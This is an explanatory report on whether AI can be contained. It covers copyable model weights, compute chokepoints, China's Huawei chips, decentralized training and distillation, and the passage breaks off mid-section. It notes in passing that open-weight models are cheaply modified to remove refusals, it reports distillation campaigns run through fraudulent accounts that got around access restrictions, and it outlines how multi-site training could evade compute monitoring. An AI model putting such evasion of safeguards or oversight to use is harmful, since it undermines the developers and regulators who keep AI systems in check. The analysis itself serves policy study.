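# Physical and practical limits on the spread of AI when models can be copied

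## What in AI can be copied, and what cannot?

A large AI model, like those behind chatbots and coding assistants, is a computer file. Making the file takes thousands of specialised chips and months of work, but copying it takes only a fast connection and a big enough disk. Many people conclude that governments cannot contain AI as they have more or less contained nuclear weapons, which need physical materials such as enriched uranium that cannot be sent over the internet. Others reply that the file does nothing without machines to run it, and that these are as hard to get as any other scarce industrial good. Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides have different uses of a model in mind.

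### From chips and data to a file, and from the file to a service

A model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a comparatively short program that combines them with the user's input. The weights store what the model has learned. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on how developers should release such models, describes weights as the parameters that define a model's behaviour. Anyone who has the weights and suitable hardware can run the model.

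Training is the computation that produces the weights. The developer starts with weights that carry no information, feeds in enormous amounts of text, code and images, and has the computers adjust the weights a little at a time so that the model's predictions come closer to the data. Later rounds refine the model, for instance by having it attempt programming tasks and shifting the weights towards the attempts that worked. Inference is the use of the finished model. The computer runs a request through the weights and produces an answer a fragment of a word at a time. Each request uses more computing power, or compute, which people measure in operations or in numbers of chips of a stated type. These are AI chips, processors built for this work, and most are graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia.

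In 2026 the French company Mistral trained a model called Large 4 and released its weights. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, reported that Mistral trained it from scratch over roughly two months on 4,000 Nvidia GPUs in its own European data centres, which is nearly six million chip-hours. On 6 October Mistral opened a preview, in which customers sent requests to the company's computers and the weights stayed with the company. Mistral says it then trained the model for three more weeks. On 29 October it put the weights, about one trillion of them, on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. This made Large 4 an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its weights. Anyone who wants a working service must still load the weights onto chips and keep those chips running. *Mistral Large 4*, an article in the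 Austrian magazine news.at, pointed out that all the examples in Mistral's documentation run the model on eight GPUs, far fewer than the 4,000 used to train it.

### The copying argument

The size of a model's weight file is the number of weights times the bits per weight. The largest open-weight models of 2026 come from Chinese companies, and the newest of them, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, has 2.8 trillion weights. According to *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, these take up 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits each and 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits, a compressed form that loses some precision. Developers now often publish something close to the compressed form. The preceding Kimi K3 takes up 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion weights, takes up 865 gigabytes, according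 to Willison (2026), in *DeepSeek V4*. A top open-weight model therefore takes up roughly one terabyte.

A terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so sending one over a connection of 1 gigabit per second takes 8,000 seconds, or about two and a quarter hours. At 10 gigabits per second, it takes 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes.

| File | Size | Time at 1 gigabit per second | Time at 10 gigabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
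| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.865 TB | 1 h 55 min | 12 min |
| Round figure | 1 TB | 2 h 13 min | 13 min |
| Kimi K3 | 1.56 TB | 3 h 28 min | 21 min |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro at 16 bits | 5.6 TB | 12 h 27 min | 1 h 15 min |

Real connections run below their nominal speed, but even at half that speed, most of these files would take only a working day to transfer instead of an afternoon. A portable drive can also move them without a network connection.

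Copying also leaves the original untouched, so the owner may not notice a theft of the weights. Each new copy is as good as the first. Someone who downloads Mistral Large 4 gets the result of those six million chip-hours without repeating the training. The new holder can then adapt the model, or remove its refusals, for far less than the original training cost.

Once a model's weights are available for public download, nobody can recall every copy, because people have stored the file locally or posted it elsewhere (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a company that runs a model on its own computers can watch how customers use it, cut off an abusive customer, repair a fault or withdraw the model, but it can do none of this with a downloaded copy. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b had over 3 million downloads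 a month when *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) appeared. The same paper counts thousands of open-weight text models modified specifically to disable safeguards.

Developers attach licences to their models. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires companies that sell access to models to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot once their revenue passes 20 million dollars in twelve months. Such terms constrain companies that comply with the law, but do little against criminal groups or foreign intelligence services.

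Even if a developer keeps a model closed, its weights can spread. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that hackers or insiders could steal the weights and run them. The weights already in circulation include capable models. According to IT之家, Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked first among open-weight models and thirteenth among all models on Agent Arena, a ranking based on real users' sessions. Together, these points make a strong case that after a single release or leak, no authority can bring the number of holders back to zero.

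### The reply: four other inputs, and the case for compute

To get work out of a model, an organisation needs the model's file, chips, electricity, people who know how to run the system, and data to adapt it or train a successor. On this view, the file is the only one of these five inputs that anybody can copy for free.

Two people can use the same weights at once, each from a separate copy, but a chip that is busy with one person's computation cannot do another's. Electricity used by one system is likewise unavailable to others. Sastry and colleagues give 10.2 kilowatts for a standard system of eight Nvidia H100 chips and more than 25 megawatts for a cluster of 20,000 chips, before cooling. Skilled people can teach others, but slowly. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) concludes that the danger of misuse of the largest open-weight models comes mainly from well-resourced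 actors, because serving and adapting such models takes both resources and expertise.

The reply applies less well to data. A dataset is a file, so once it is public it spreads as easily as weights do. Some data stays scarce because its owners have not published it, such as a company's internal records or material that a developer has paid experts to write. The reply applies best to chips and power. Sastry and colleagues argued that governments could steer AI through compute because compute has four properties that the other inputs lack.

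Outsiders can detect the compute used to train a leading model. Training takes tens of thousands of chips in one place, in buildings that can cover several football fields and need large cooling systems and power connections. By one estimate, only about 140 data centres exceeded roughly 100 megawatts in 2023. But an operator could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and a satellite picture of a building does not show which programs run in it.

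Computing hardware is also excludable, meaning that its owner can keep others from using it. Whoever holds a chip controls its network connection and power supply, so they can refuse a customer or cut off an intruder once they discover the intrusion. Published information can't be controlled this way. For example, the American government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s.

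Chips are quantifiable in the sense that a regulator can count them and state what each can do, in operations per second, memory and the speed of its links to other chips. The regulator can then set a threshold in a rule. Nobody has a comparable unit for the talent of a research team. The nearest substitutes are measures such as citation counts, which favour older researchers and vary by field.

The last property is that the supply chain has very few suppliers. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*. To print the finest patterns on a chip, TSMC depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. If these firms refuse a buyer, the buyer has few alternatives, and new suppliers take many years to build up.

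Sastry and colleagues compared the inputs to training, and the trained model that results, on all four counts:

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

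These ratings are judgements. In the column for the trained model, the "medium" for excludability presumably averages two very different situations, since a developer can withhold weights it has kept secret but not weights it has released. The "high" for concentration reflects how few organisations can produce a leading model.

The paper has drawn criticism, some of it from its own contributors. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary for general readers by Heim, Anderljung and two other authors of the nineteen, acknowledges that several co-authors work at OpenAI and calls suspicion of bias towards AI developers "healthy". It also warns that better algorithms and hardware keep reducing the compute needed for any given level of ability, which makes that level harder to detect and to deny. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that policies which rely on these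 properties tend to assume technical feasibility without demonstrating it. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) assumes that control over chips works but objects to its use, because the features that let a government deny chips to a dangerous user also let a few states and companies keep them from everyone else.

A more basic limit is that the first two properties hold only for compute in large quantities. A hall of 20,000 chips is hard to hide and its suppliers know the buyer, whereas eight chips in a rack look like any other office equipment. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that compute controls will work less well on small deployments, especially when the weights are easy to obtain.

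### Making a model, running one copy, running many

"Can AI be contained?" therefore runs together at least three questions, and the answers differ.

Very few organisations can make a frontier model, meaning one at or near the best general ability of its date. Mistral used 4,000 GPUs for two months to train Large 4, and a frontier model probably takes more, since Large 4 still trails the leading Chinese open-weight models on the general index that news.at cites. Someone who downloads a model gets the finished weights, but not the cluster or the team that could produce the next set.

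Running one copy is far easier. Depending on the model, it takes anything from a single eight-GPU server to the 64 or more accelerators (AI chips) that Moonshot recommends for Kimi K3, according to iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3's open weights are here*. The copying argument is strongest here, because the file is free, the hardware is modest by industrial standards, and there is little for an observer to see.

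Running many copies of a model is still physically limited, because a model in heavy demand needs thousands of chips to serve its users. Inference for the public already takes up most of the world's AI compute. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate by Amazon's cloud division that inference made up 90% of its own workload. An organisation need not own the chips, however. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Willison found seven providers already selling access to it, most of them at 3 dollars per million tokens (word fragments) of input and 15 dollars per million of output. The number of copies an organisation can run is therefore limited by its money and by whatever checks the providers make. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that developers can also rent capacity in another country to get around controls that depend on where the hardware is.

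Copying a model, training its successor and running many copies require different resources, and which of these matters most depends on the harm in view. Someone who can download a model may be unable to build its successor, and a stolen copy may be harmful even if only a few firms can train such a model. If a model could help to design a dangerous pathogen, one copy might be enough, because the design would then spread as information. A government that wants software to read the messages of an entire population needs a great many copies running day and night, which requires data centres that others can see and chips that somebody has to sell or rent to it.

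## How scarce is the hardware needed to train a frontier model?

Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 GPUs, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026). Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to keep the option of stopping AI development, and his proposals depend on those chips staying hard to get. They are hard to get mainly because few companies can make them. Production spans several industries, and at some steps only one to three companies in the world can do the work.

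The number of operations used to train a model is harder to establish than the number of chips. No public estimate seems to exist for any of the leading closed models of 2026. The developer's disclosures about Mistral Large 4 allow a rough calculation. If each GPU sustained 400 trillion operations per second, about 40% of an H100's peak at 16-bit precision, nearly six million chip-hours come to about 8 × 10²⁴ operations. The figure could be two or three times higher if the GPUs were newer.

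### Lithography and fabrication

Lithography machines use light to print a chip's circuit patterns onto a silicon wafer, layer by layer. Shorter wavelengths print finer patterns, and extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only ASML makes, use the shortest wavelength in commercial production. ASML shipped 44 standard EUV machines in 2025 and plans to make about 65 in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). In the third quarter, ASML took in 4.1 billion euros for 17 EUV machines, or roughly 240 million euros each.

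In July, ASML (2026) announced that it would add 30% to its EUV capacity for 2027, bringing it to about 85 machines, and was looking into another 30% for 2028, which would bring it to about 110. By October the company no longer expected this to satisfy its customers in either year, and some were already asking about machines for 2029 and 2030 (International Business Times, *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030*, 2026). Even TSMC, the largest buyer, may not get all the machines it wants. *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production* (Lapedus, 2026) quotes an analyst at the investment bank TD Cowen who expected TSMC to get 38 of 88 machines in 2027, against a demand of about 45.

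Three companies now make chips at the most advanced level, which the industry calls 2 nanometres (nm). Intel and Samsung brought their first 2 nm products to market in early 2026, ahead of TSMC, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). These were processors for personal computers and phones. Nearly all AI chip designers, including Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD, have instead chosen TSMC's slightly older 3 nm process. The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* (2026) cites estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis that AI takes up just under 60% of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2026 and will take up 86% in 2027.

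TSMC's share of all contract chipmaking reached 75% in the third quarter of 2026, and Samsung came second with 6.4%, according to Counterpoint Research (2026). That market includes simpler chips for cars and household goods. TSMC's share is higher for AI chips, at about 90% according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board.

Barnett points out that new semiconductor manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature. A newcomer that follows a known path can presumably go faster, but even TSMC, which already has the process, the staff and the customers, can't expand quickly. On its October earnings call, TSMC announced an additional 3 nm plant in Tainan, Taiwan, that should start volume production in the first half of 2028, about a year and a half after the call (transcribed in 张 2026, *台积电法说会*). Its second plant in Arizona, where the building is already finished, will start in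 the third quarter of 2027. TSMC's investment budget for 2026 is 60 to 64 billion dollars. That is roughly five times the annual revenue of SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, based on SMIC's second-quarter sales of about 3 billion dollars.

### Memory and packaging

An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor. During training, the processor constantly fetches weights and intermediate results from this memory, and it sits idle if they arrive too slowly. Three companies supply the latest HBM: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

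According to The Decoder, HBM needs roughly three times as much wafer capacity as ordinary memory, and the next generation, HBM4, could need nearly four times as much. Each HBM stack therefore displaces a larger amount of memory for phones and computers, whose prices have risen. Memory makers are expanding, and ASML expects its sales of memory-production equipment to grow by about 75% in 2026, but much of that equipment won't produce chips until later years.

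The processor and memory stacks then have to go onto a common base that connects them through very fine wiring. TSMC's version of this advanced packaging is called CoWoS. Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, reported in September that CoWoS and TSMC's two most advanced processes were in short supply, and that Nvidia and Apple continued to take most of the capacity. TSMC's chief executive told investors that it already mass-produces packages five times as large as the area a lithography machine can expose at once. He believed that no competitor could do the same, although he has a commercial interest in saying so.

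### Design, data centres and power

More companies can design an AI chip than can manufacture one. The designers include Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei. Amazon's chip unit recently obtained more of TSMC's 3 nm capacity. A new designer still has to secure manufacturing capacity and persuade developers to leave CUDA, the software most of them use to program Nvidia's chips.

The data centre is the least concentrated step, because construction firms and power companies exist everywhere, but its size makes it difficult to build. A cluster of 100,000 H100s draws about 130 megawatts before cooling, based on Sastry and colleagues' figure of 10.2 kilowatts per eight chips. The biggest projects of 2026 use more chips than this. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips in one data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip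 to take on Nvidia*, and Huawei says its networking technology will soon link up to 100,000 chips in a single cluster.

Many people in the industry worry that electricity will run short before chips do. TSMC sent staff to American data centre sites to check on construction and power supply, and its chief executive said that the reports were good and the cloud companies well prepared. TSMC has a strong reason to check carefully, because its factories would sit idle if customers could not power their chips, but it also has a reason to reassure its investors. A power shortage can slow a particular site or country for years, but power is a poor chokepoint because a government can build power stations without a foreign supplier's permission.

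The times in the last column of this table are rough judgements based on how long existing suppliers take to expand and on the industry's history.

| Step | Capable companies | Output or share in 2026 | Time a newcomer would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML | About 65 machines | A decade or more |
| Leading-edge fabrication | TSMC, Samsung, Intel | TSMC: about 90% of the most advanced AI chips | A decade or more |
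| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Short supply | Several years |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, well ahead of others | Short supply | Several years |
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and others | Nvidia is among TSMC's largest customers | A few years |
| Data centre and power | Many | Sites for 100,000 chips and more | One to several years |

### Who has the compute

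A few organisations hold most of the world's AI compute. Barnett notes that the vast majority of AI chips, weighted by performance, sit in relatively few large data centres. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes the infrastructure as largely dominated by American and Chinese hyperscalers, the companies that run the biggest cloud services.

Where chips are made is a poor guide to where they are used. Taiwan and South Korea accounted for 63% of ASML's chipmaking equipment sales in the third quarter and the United States for 13%, yet American firms are the main customers for the AI chips made with that equipment.

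Any division of compute by country also depends on whether one counts the chips within a country's borders or the chips its companies use. The difference is large for China. According to Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that chips rented in other countries could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027.

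### China's own chips

China is the best test of how scarce this hardware is. It has money, engineers and a government that has made self-sufficiency a priority, but the United States and its allies have cut it off from EUV machines and the latest foreign HBM. If China can still produce enough good AI chips to train a frontier model, the barriers are lower than the small number of suppliers suggests.

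Huawei's current AI chips, the Ascend 950 family, come in two versions. The 950PR is meant mainly for processing the user's request during inference, and the 950DT for training and for generating the answer. SMIC makes the 950PR without extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, on a process comparable to TSMC's older 7 nm generation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). Without EUV, a manufacturer has to print the finest patterns in several exposures, each of which takes time and can introduce defects. SMIC gets substantially fewer working chips from a wafer than TSMC does on equivalent processes.

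Huawei's Ascend 950DT has 144 gigabytes of memory with a bandwidth of 4 terabytes per second, while the 950PR has 128 gigabytes at 1.6 terabytes per second, according to *Следующее поколение DeepSeek будут обучать на китайских ускорителях Huawei Ascend* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT. Megaobzor's *У Huawei заказали 160 тысяч ускорителей Ascend 950DT* gives the 950DT's peak speed as about one petaflop (a thousand trillion operations per second) at 8-bit precision. Nvidia lists nearly two petaflops for the H100, which it launched in 2022. By peak speed alone, which is a crude measure, DeepSeek's 160,000 chips in Inner Mongolia would equal about 80,000 H100s.

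Huawei aimed to make roughly 750,000 of the 950PR in 2026. If that chip also runs about half as fast as an H100, the year's output would equal about 375,000 H100s, enough for three clusters at the top of Barnett's range. So China would have enough raw computing power for a few frontier training runs. But the 950PR's slow memory makes it a poor training chip, and Chinese cloud companies want more of them to serve their customers than Huawei planned to make. For comparison, SemiAnalysis calculated that TSMC could make 700,000 additional Rubin GPUs, Nvidia's newest generation, by shifting a quarter of its 3 nm smartphone wafers to AI.

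Memory looks like the tightest part of the Chinese supply chain. *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese manufacturer, including the leading memory maker CXMT, produces high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in volume yet. Huawei says it designs the memory in the Ascend 950 itself, but it has not named the manufacturer and has disclosed little about production, so outsiders cannot tell how many chips it can equip. The price of the 950PR reportedly rose about 20% after demand surged in the spring. Huawei later raised the price of the 950DT, which has faster memory, by 60% and told customers that components were scarce. A shortage of HBM is a likely reason for the larger increase, though demand may also have grown in the meantime.

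Chinese companies still account for about 20% of ASML's revenue in 2026, but they can buy only the lithography machines that export rules allow. Huawei tries to make up for the lack of EUV machines with methods such as a design technique it calls LogicFolding and linking very large numbers of weaker chips. Linking weaker chips can work for training, but it takes more electricity and networking equipment, and more chips can fail during a run.

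So far, Chinese developers have used Huawei's chips mostly for inference. The Straits Times reported in September that DeepSeek and other leading Chinese laboratories still trained largely on Nvidia hardware, some of it smuggled or rented abroad. *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026) reports that Shenzhen's city government announced in June that a cluster of 1,000 older Ascend 910C chips had post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-weight model. Post-training refines a model after pre-training, the long first phase, and usually takes far less compute. If the government's claim is accurate, the chips can update every weight of a very large model, but that isn't evidence that they can train one from scratch.

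DeepSeek's next model may provide that evidence. In early November, the Chinese newspaper STAR Market Daily cited several industry sources as saying that the company would train V5 on Ascend chips (TechNode, *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026). *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026) adds that the Ascend 950 would be the core training hardware and that training could take place in 2027. Both reports describe a plan and rely on unnamed sources. If DeepSeek carries out the plan and V5 comes close to the best models of its time, it will have shown that a developer can train a strong model without TSMC, EUV or Korean memory. If DeepSeek returns to Nvidia chips partway through, that would suggest the Ascend clusters' software or reliability is still not good enough. In either case, other large Chinese companies remain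 heavily dependent on CUDA for training.

### Is the concentration temporary?

A Chatham House commentary argues against treating American chips as a permanent chokepoint, because smugglers get around export controls, better algorithms reduce the need for compute, and using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. These reasons may all be true even if no one else learns to make the chips. The commentary's one example about manufacturing is Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone of 2023, which alarmed American officials because export controls had failed to prevent it.

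TSMC and SMIC are both gaining share in contract chipmaking. TSMC's share rose from 73% to 75% within a quarter. SMIC's sales rose by 20% in the second quarter and its share went from 5.1% to 5.4%, according to figures from the research firm TrendForce that Focus Taiwan published. At that size, SMIC will remain a small competitor for years unless it keeps growing extraordinarily fast.

Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC wants to increase its 7 nm and 5 nm output fivefold within two years, to 100,000 wafers a month, and that Huawei is adding two plants of its own. Huawei has also moved its next training chip, the 960DT, from late 2027 to the first quarter of that year, and says each generation will have roughly double the computing power of the last. That narrows the gap with Nvidia only if Nvidia's chips improve more slowly. When Huawei presented this schedule, it conceded that it could not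 meet demand, and its chairman did not explain how it would solve its manufacturing problems (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*).

China's dependence on foreign chips is most likely shrinking over a period of years, mainly because it is making more chips and less because it is making better ones. Little has changed for everyone else. A country without its own chip industry still has to buy from companies that depend on TSMC. If Huawei ever has chips to spare, it could become a second source, and it is already exploring sales in Malaysia and Egypt, but another government would control that supply.

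### What limits supply in late 2026

For companies that can buy from TSMC, the limit at the end of 2026 is factory output. Electricity delays individual projects, but TSMC's checks suggest that its big customers can power the chips they receive. 3 nm wafers, packaging and memory are all in short supply, so it is hard to single out one bottleneck. The memory shortage is probably the hardest to relieve. High memory prices have weakened smartphone sales, which frees 3 nm wafers for AI chips, and those chips add to demand for high-bandwidth memory (HBM). From 2027, the number of EUV machines will limit how fast both logic and memory factories can grow.

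In China, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is probably the main limit, followed by the number of working processors SMIC gets from each wafer. If SMIC solved its yield problem, Huawei could make many more processors but might not have enough memory for them. China's ability to train large models would therefore gain more from its first high-volume HBM producer than from another processor plant.

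## Can a strong model be built without a large cluster?

Developers who can't get tens of thousands of AI chips have reason to try to train a strong model with fewer chips, or with chips in many places. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that regulators who rely on developers' own compute figures cannot rule out three ways around a limit: spreading a training run over several sites, training a model on another model's outputs (distillation), and further training of a finished model (fine-tuning). All three work to some extent, but they differ in how many chips they save and how good the resulting model is.

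### Training over many sites

In ordinary training, each group of chips processes its own share of a batch of data and calculates how the weights should change. The groups then combine their changes so that all hold identical weights before the next batch. This happens several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*. If a model is too big for one chip's memory, the chips that hold its different parts must also pass intermediate results to each other. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, put link speeds at hundreds of gigabytes per second within a server and tens between servers. On slower links, the chips spend most of their time waiting. A single failed chip can also stop the whole run. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days when it trained Llama 3 405B on 16,384 H100s.

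Household internet connections are thousands of times slower than this. *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, uses DeepSeek's V3 model, which has 671 billion weights, as an example. At a typical upload speed of 60 megabits per second, one exchange of updates would take about eight days. The training run needed about 235,000 exchanges, so it would have taken about 5,000 years.

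The usual solution is to exchange updates less often. In DiLoCo, published in 2023, every site receives a full copy of the model and trains it on its own data for many steps without contacting the others. Each site then calculates how much its weights have changed. The system averages these changes over all sites, uses the average to update the shared model, and sends the new version back. With 500 steps between exchanges, the sites send 500 times less data than if they exchanged updates after every step. They can reduce it further by sending only the largest changes and rounding those to a few bits.

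The copies drift apart between exchanges, so the averaged update is somewhat worse than one from ordinary training. This penalty is small with few sites and grows as more are added. In *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025), a small language model's perplexity (a measure of prediction error) rose from 34.1 to 35.4 when two machines exchanged updates every 128 steps, but fell slightly with four machines. According to Epoch AI, going from one site to eight has the same effect as losing a third of the training compute. If that trend continued to 10,000 sites, they would need about six times as many operations as a single cluster to train an equally good model.

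Several groups have trained models this way in public. The operation counts in the first three rows of this table come from a common rule of thumb, six operations per weight per token. The count for Mistral Large 4 is the rough estimate from its chip-hours.

| Run | Weights | Training data | Operations | Hardware or participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion tokens | 2.6 × 10²² | 330 nodes, mostly consumer GPUs |
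| Consilience 40B | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion tokens | 2.9 × 10²³ | Approved participants only |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion tokens | 4.8 × 10²³ | Up to 20 groups of at least eight Nvidia B200s |
| Mistral Large 4 | About 1 trillion | Not known | About 8 × 10²⁴ | 4,000 GPUs in Mistral's data centres |

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes what it calls the largest run of its kind. The participants trained for 20 minutes at a time and then took about 70 seconds to exchange updates over ordinary internet connections, so the chips were busy about 94.5% of the time. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023 and had trained on almost twice as much text. Slow connections therefore did little harm at this scale, but a model comparable to Llama 2 is more than three years behind the frontier.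 A version of Consilience 40B, also from a large distributed run, scored only 24.2% in the same comparison, about the same as guessing among four answers, so such a run doesn't guarantee a useful model.

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs done over the internet had used about 1,000 times less compute than models such as xAI's Grok 4. Covenant-72B falls in the same range. Epoch AI also found that frontier training compute was growing about fivefold a year, so these runs probably used several thousand times less compute than the leading models of late 2026.

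Closing the gap would take far more chips than these projects have attracted. Each Covenant participant had to supply at least eight B200s, which amounts to a data-centre server. Pluralis lowered this requirement by splitting its model into seven stages, so each participant needed only enough memory for one. Its network of mostly consumer GPUs reached 63% of the efficiency of an H100 cluster, even though participants kept joining and leaving over the 40 days. But Pluralis-8B used only about a twentieth of Covenant-72B's compute. No Pluralis participant held the complete weights, which makes such a model harder to copy.

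Epoch AI looked at two other networks to judge how far such projects might grow. Folding@home, in which volunteers lend their computers to simulate proteins, could at its peak have performed about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, roughly what the leading models of 2023 and early 2024 required. Bitcoin miners own equipment worth about 30 billion dollars, enough to buy a data centre for a frontier training run. The Bitcoin comparison is weaker, because miners earn money directly from their machines and nobody has yet found an equally reliable way to pay people for helping to train a model. Compute for training over the internet has grown about twentyfold a year since 2020. If it and frontier training compute both kept growing at their current rates, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doesn't expect this before 2030.

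Large companies have their own reasons to spread a training run across several sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes community projects from cloud companies that link several of their own data centres. A company might do this because no single location can supply enough electricity. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites, although Epoch AI expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first. Another reason is reliability. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a team at Google, describes a training method in which the other sites keep working when one fails. In simulations with 2.4 million chips, the system did useful work 86% of the time when the run was divided among 16 groups, compared with 40% for a single group. The team's real experiments used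 only thousands of chips.

The method is therefore most useful to organisations that already have many chips. A government with several medium-sized data centres might also combine them for a training run too large for any one of them. Barnett considers this one of the main ways someone could train a dangerous model on clusters too small for inspectors to monitor, but he adds that the total compute would still have to be large, so the developer would still need to obtain many chips.

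### Distillation

Distillation saves compute by using work that another developer has already done. A developer sends many questions or tasks to a strong model, called the teacher, and trains its own model, the student, to give similar answers. Researchers developed the technique in the early 2010s to make models cheaper to run, and companies still use it on their own models for that purpose. The student's developer needs only the teacher's outputs, as Financial Express' *What is AI distillation* points out. Competitors can therefore copy part of a model's ability even if its developer keeps the weights secret.

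A student model trained on a larger teacher model's answers gets a supply of good examples. In programming and mathematics, a full answer shows the steps as well as the result, so the student's developer spends less on experts and on trial and error. But the student learns only what the teacher's answers cover, which depends on the questions asked. It may imitate the teacher's style without solving new problems equally well, and it can pick up the teacher's mistakes. It also needs enough weights and earlier training to use the examples.

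American laboratories made several accusations of distillation in 2026. In February, OpenAI told a committee of the House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had got around its access restrictions to collect its models' outputs, according to the legal and policy site Just Security. The same month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of an even larger campaign. The National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint warning on 8 September that named six Chinese companies. Since its February disclosure, Anthropic has attributed further campaigns to seven laboratories in China. At the end of September, OpenAI accused Moonshot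 of distillation on a wide scale, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

Alibaba had not responded to a request for comment when the Chinese state newspaper Global Times covered the June accusation (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). Responding to the September warning, a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to hold back Chinese companies.

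Neither side disputes that distillation is common, and Anthropic calls it a legitimate method when developers apply it to their own models. They disagree about whether these companies obtained the outputs improperly and how much the companies gained from them. American courts have not settled whether distilling a competitor's model breaks trade secrets law, according to The Indian Express' *Is China really stealing AI from American companies?*. In the same article, Charles O'Neill of Baseten, an American company that sells access to Chinese models, says people exaggerate how much of those models' ability comes from Anthropic. Baseten has a commercial interest in that view, as Anthropic and OpenAI do in theirs.

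If each of the 16 million exchanges in the February figure contained 5,000 tokens, a generous guess for ordinary questions, they would total about 80 billion tokens, shared among three companies. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, nearly 200 times as many. So Claude's answers could not have replaced the main training run, but they could have made a real difference afterwards, when developers refine a model on much smaller amounts of carefully chosen data. Lidin and colleagues, for example, used fewer than 15 billion tokens to turn Covenant-72B into a chatbot.

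Models that their developers may have partly distilled come close to the frontier. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) judges that DeepSeek's 2025 model and Kimi K3 fell slightly short of the best American models and cost far less. Moonshot's later Kimi K3.1 Pro is also close behind, in thirteenth place among all models on Agent Arena. Every model trained over the internet is much further behind. No one can say how much distillation narrowed the gap, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the American disclosures do not measure its contribution to Chinese AI as a whole. The developers of these models also had large clusters and capable research teams. A developer without a cluster can't pre-train a student model of that size and has to distill into an existing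 model instead.

### Starting from an open-weight model

A developer without a large cluster can download an open-weight model and continue training it, either on examples of good answers or by reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own successful attempts at tasks.

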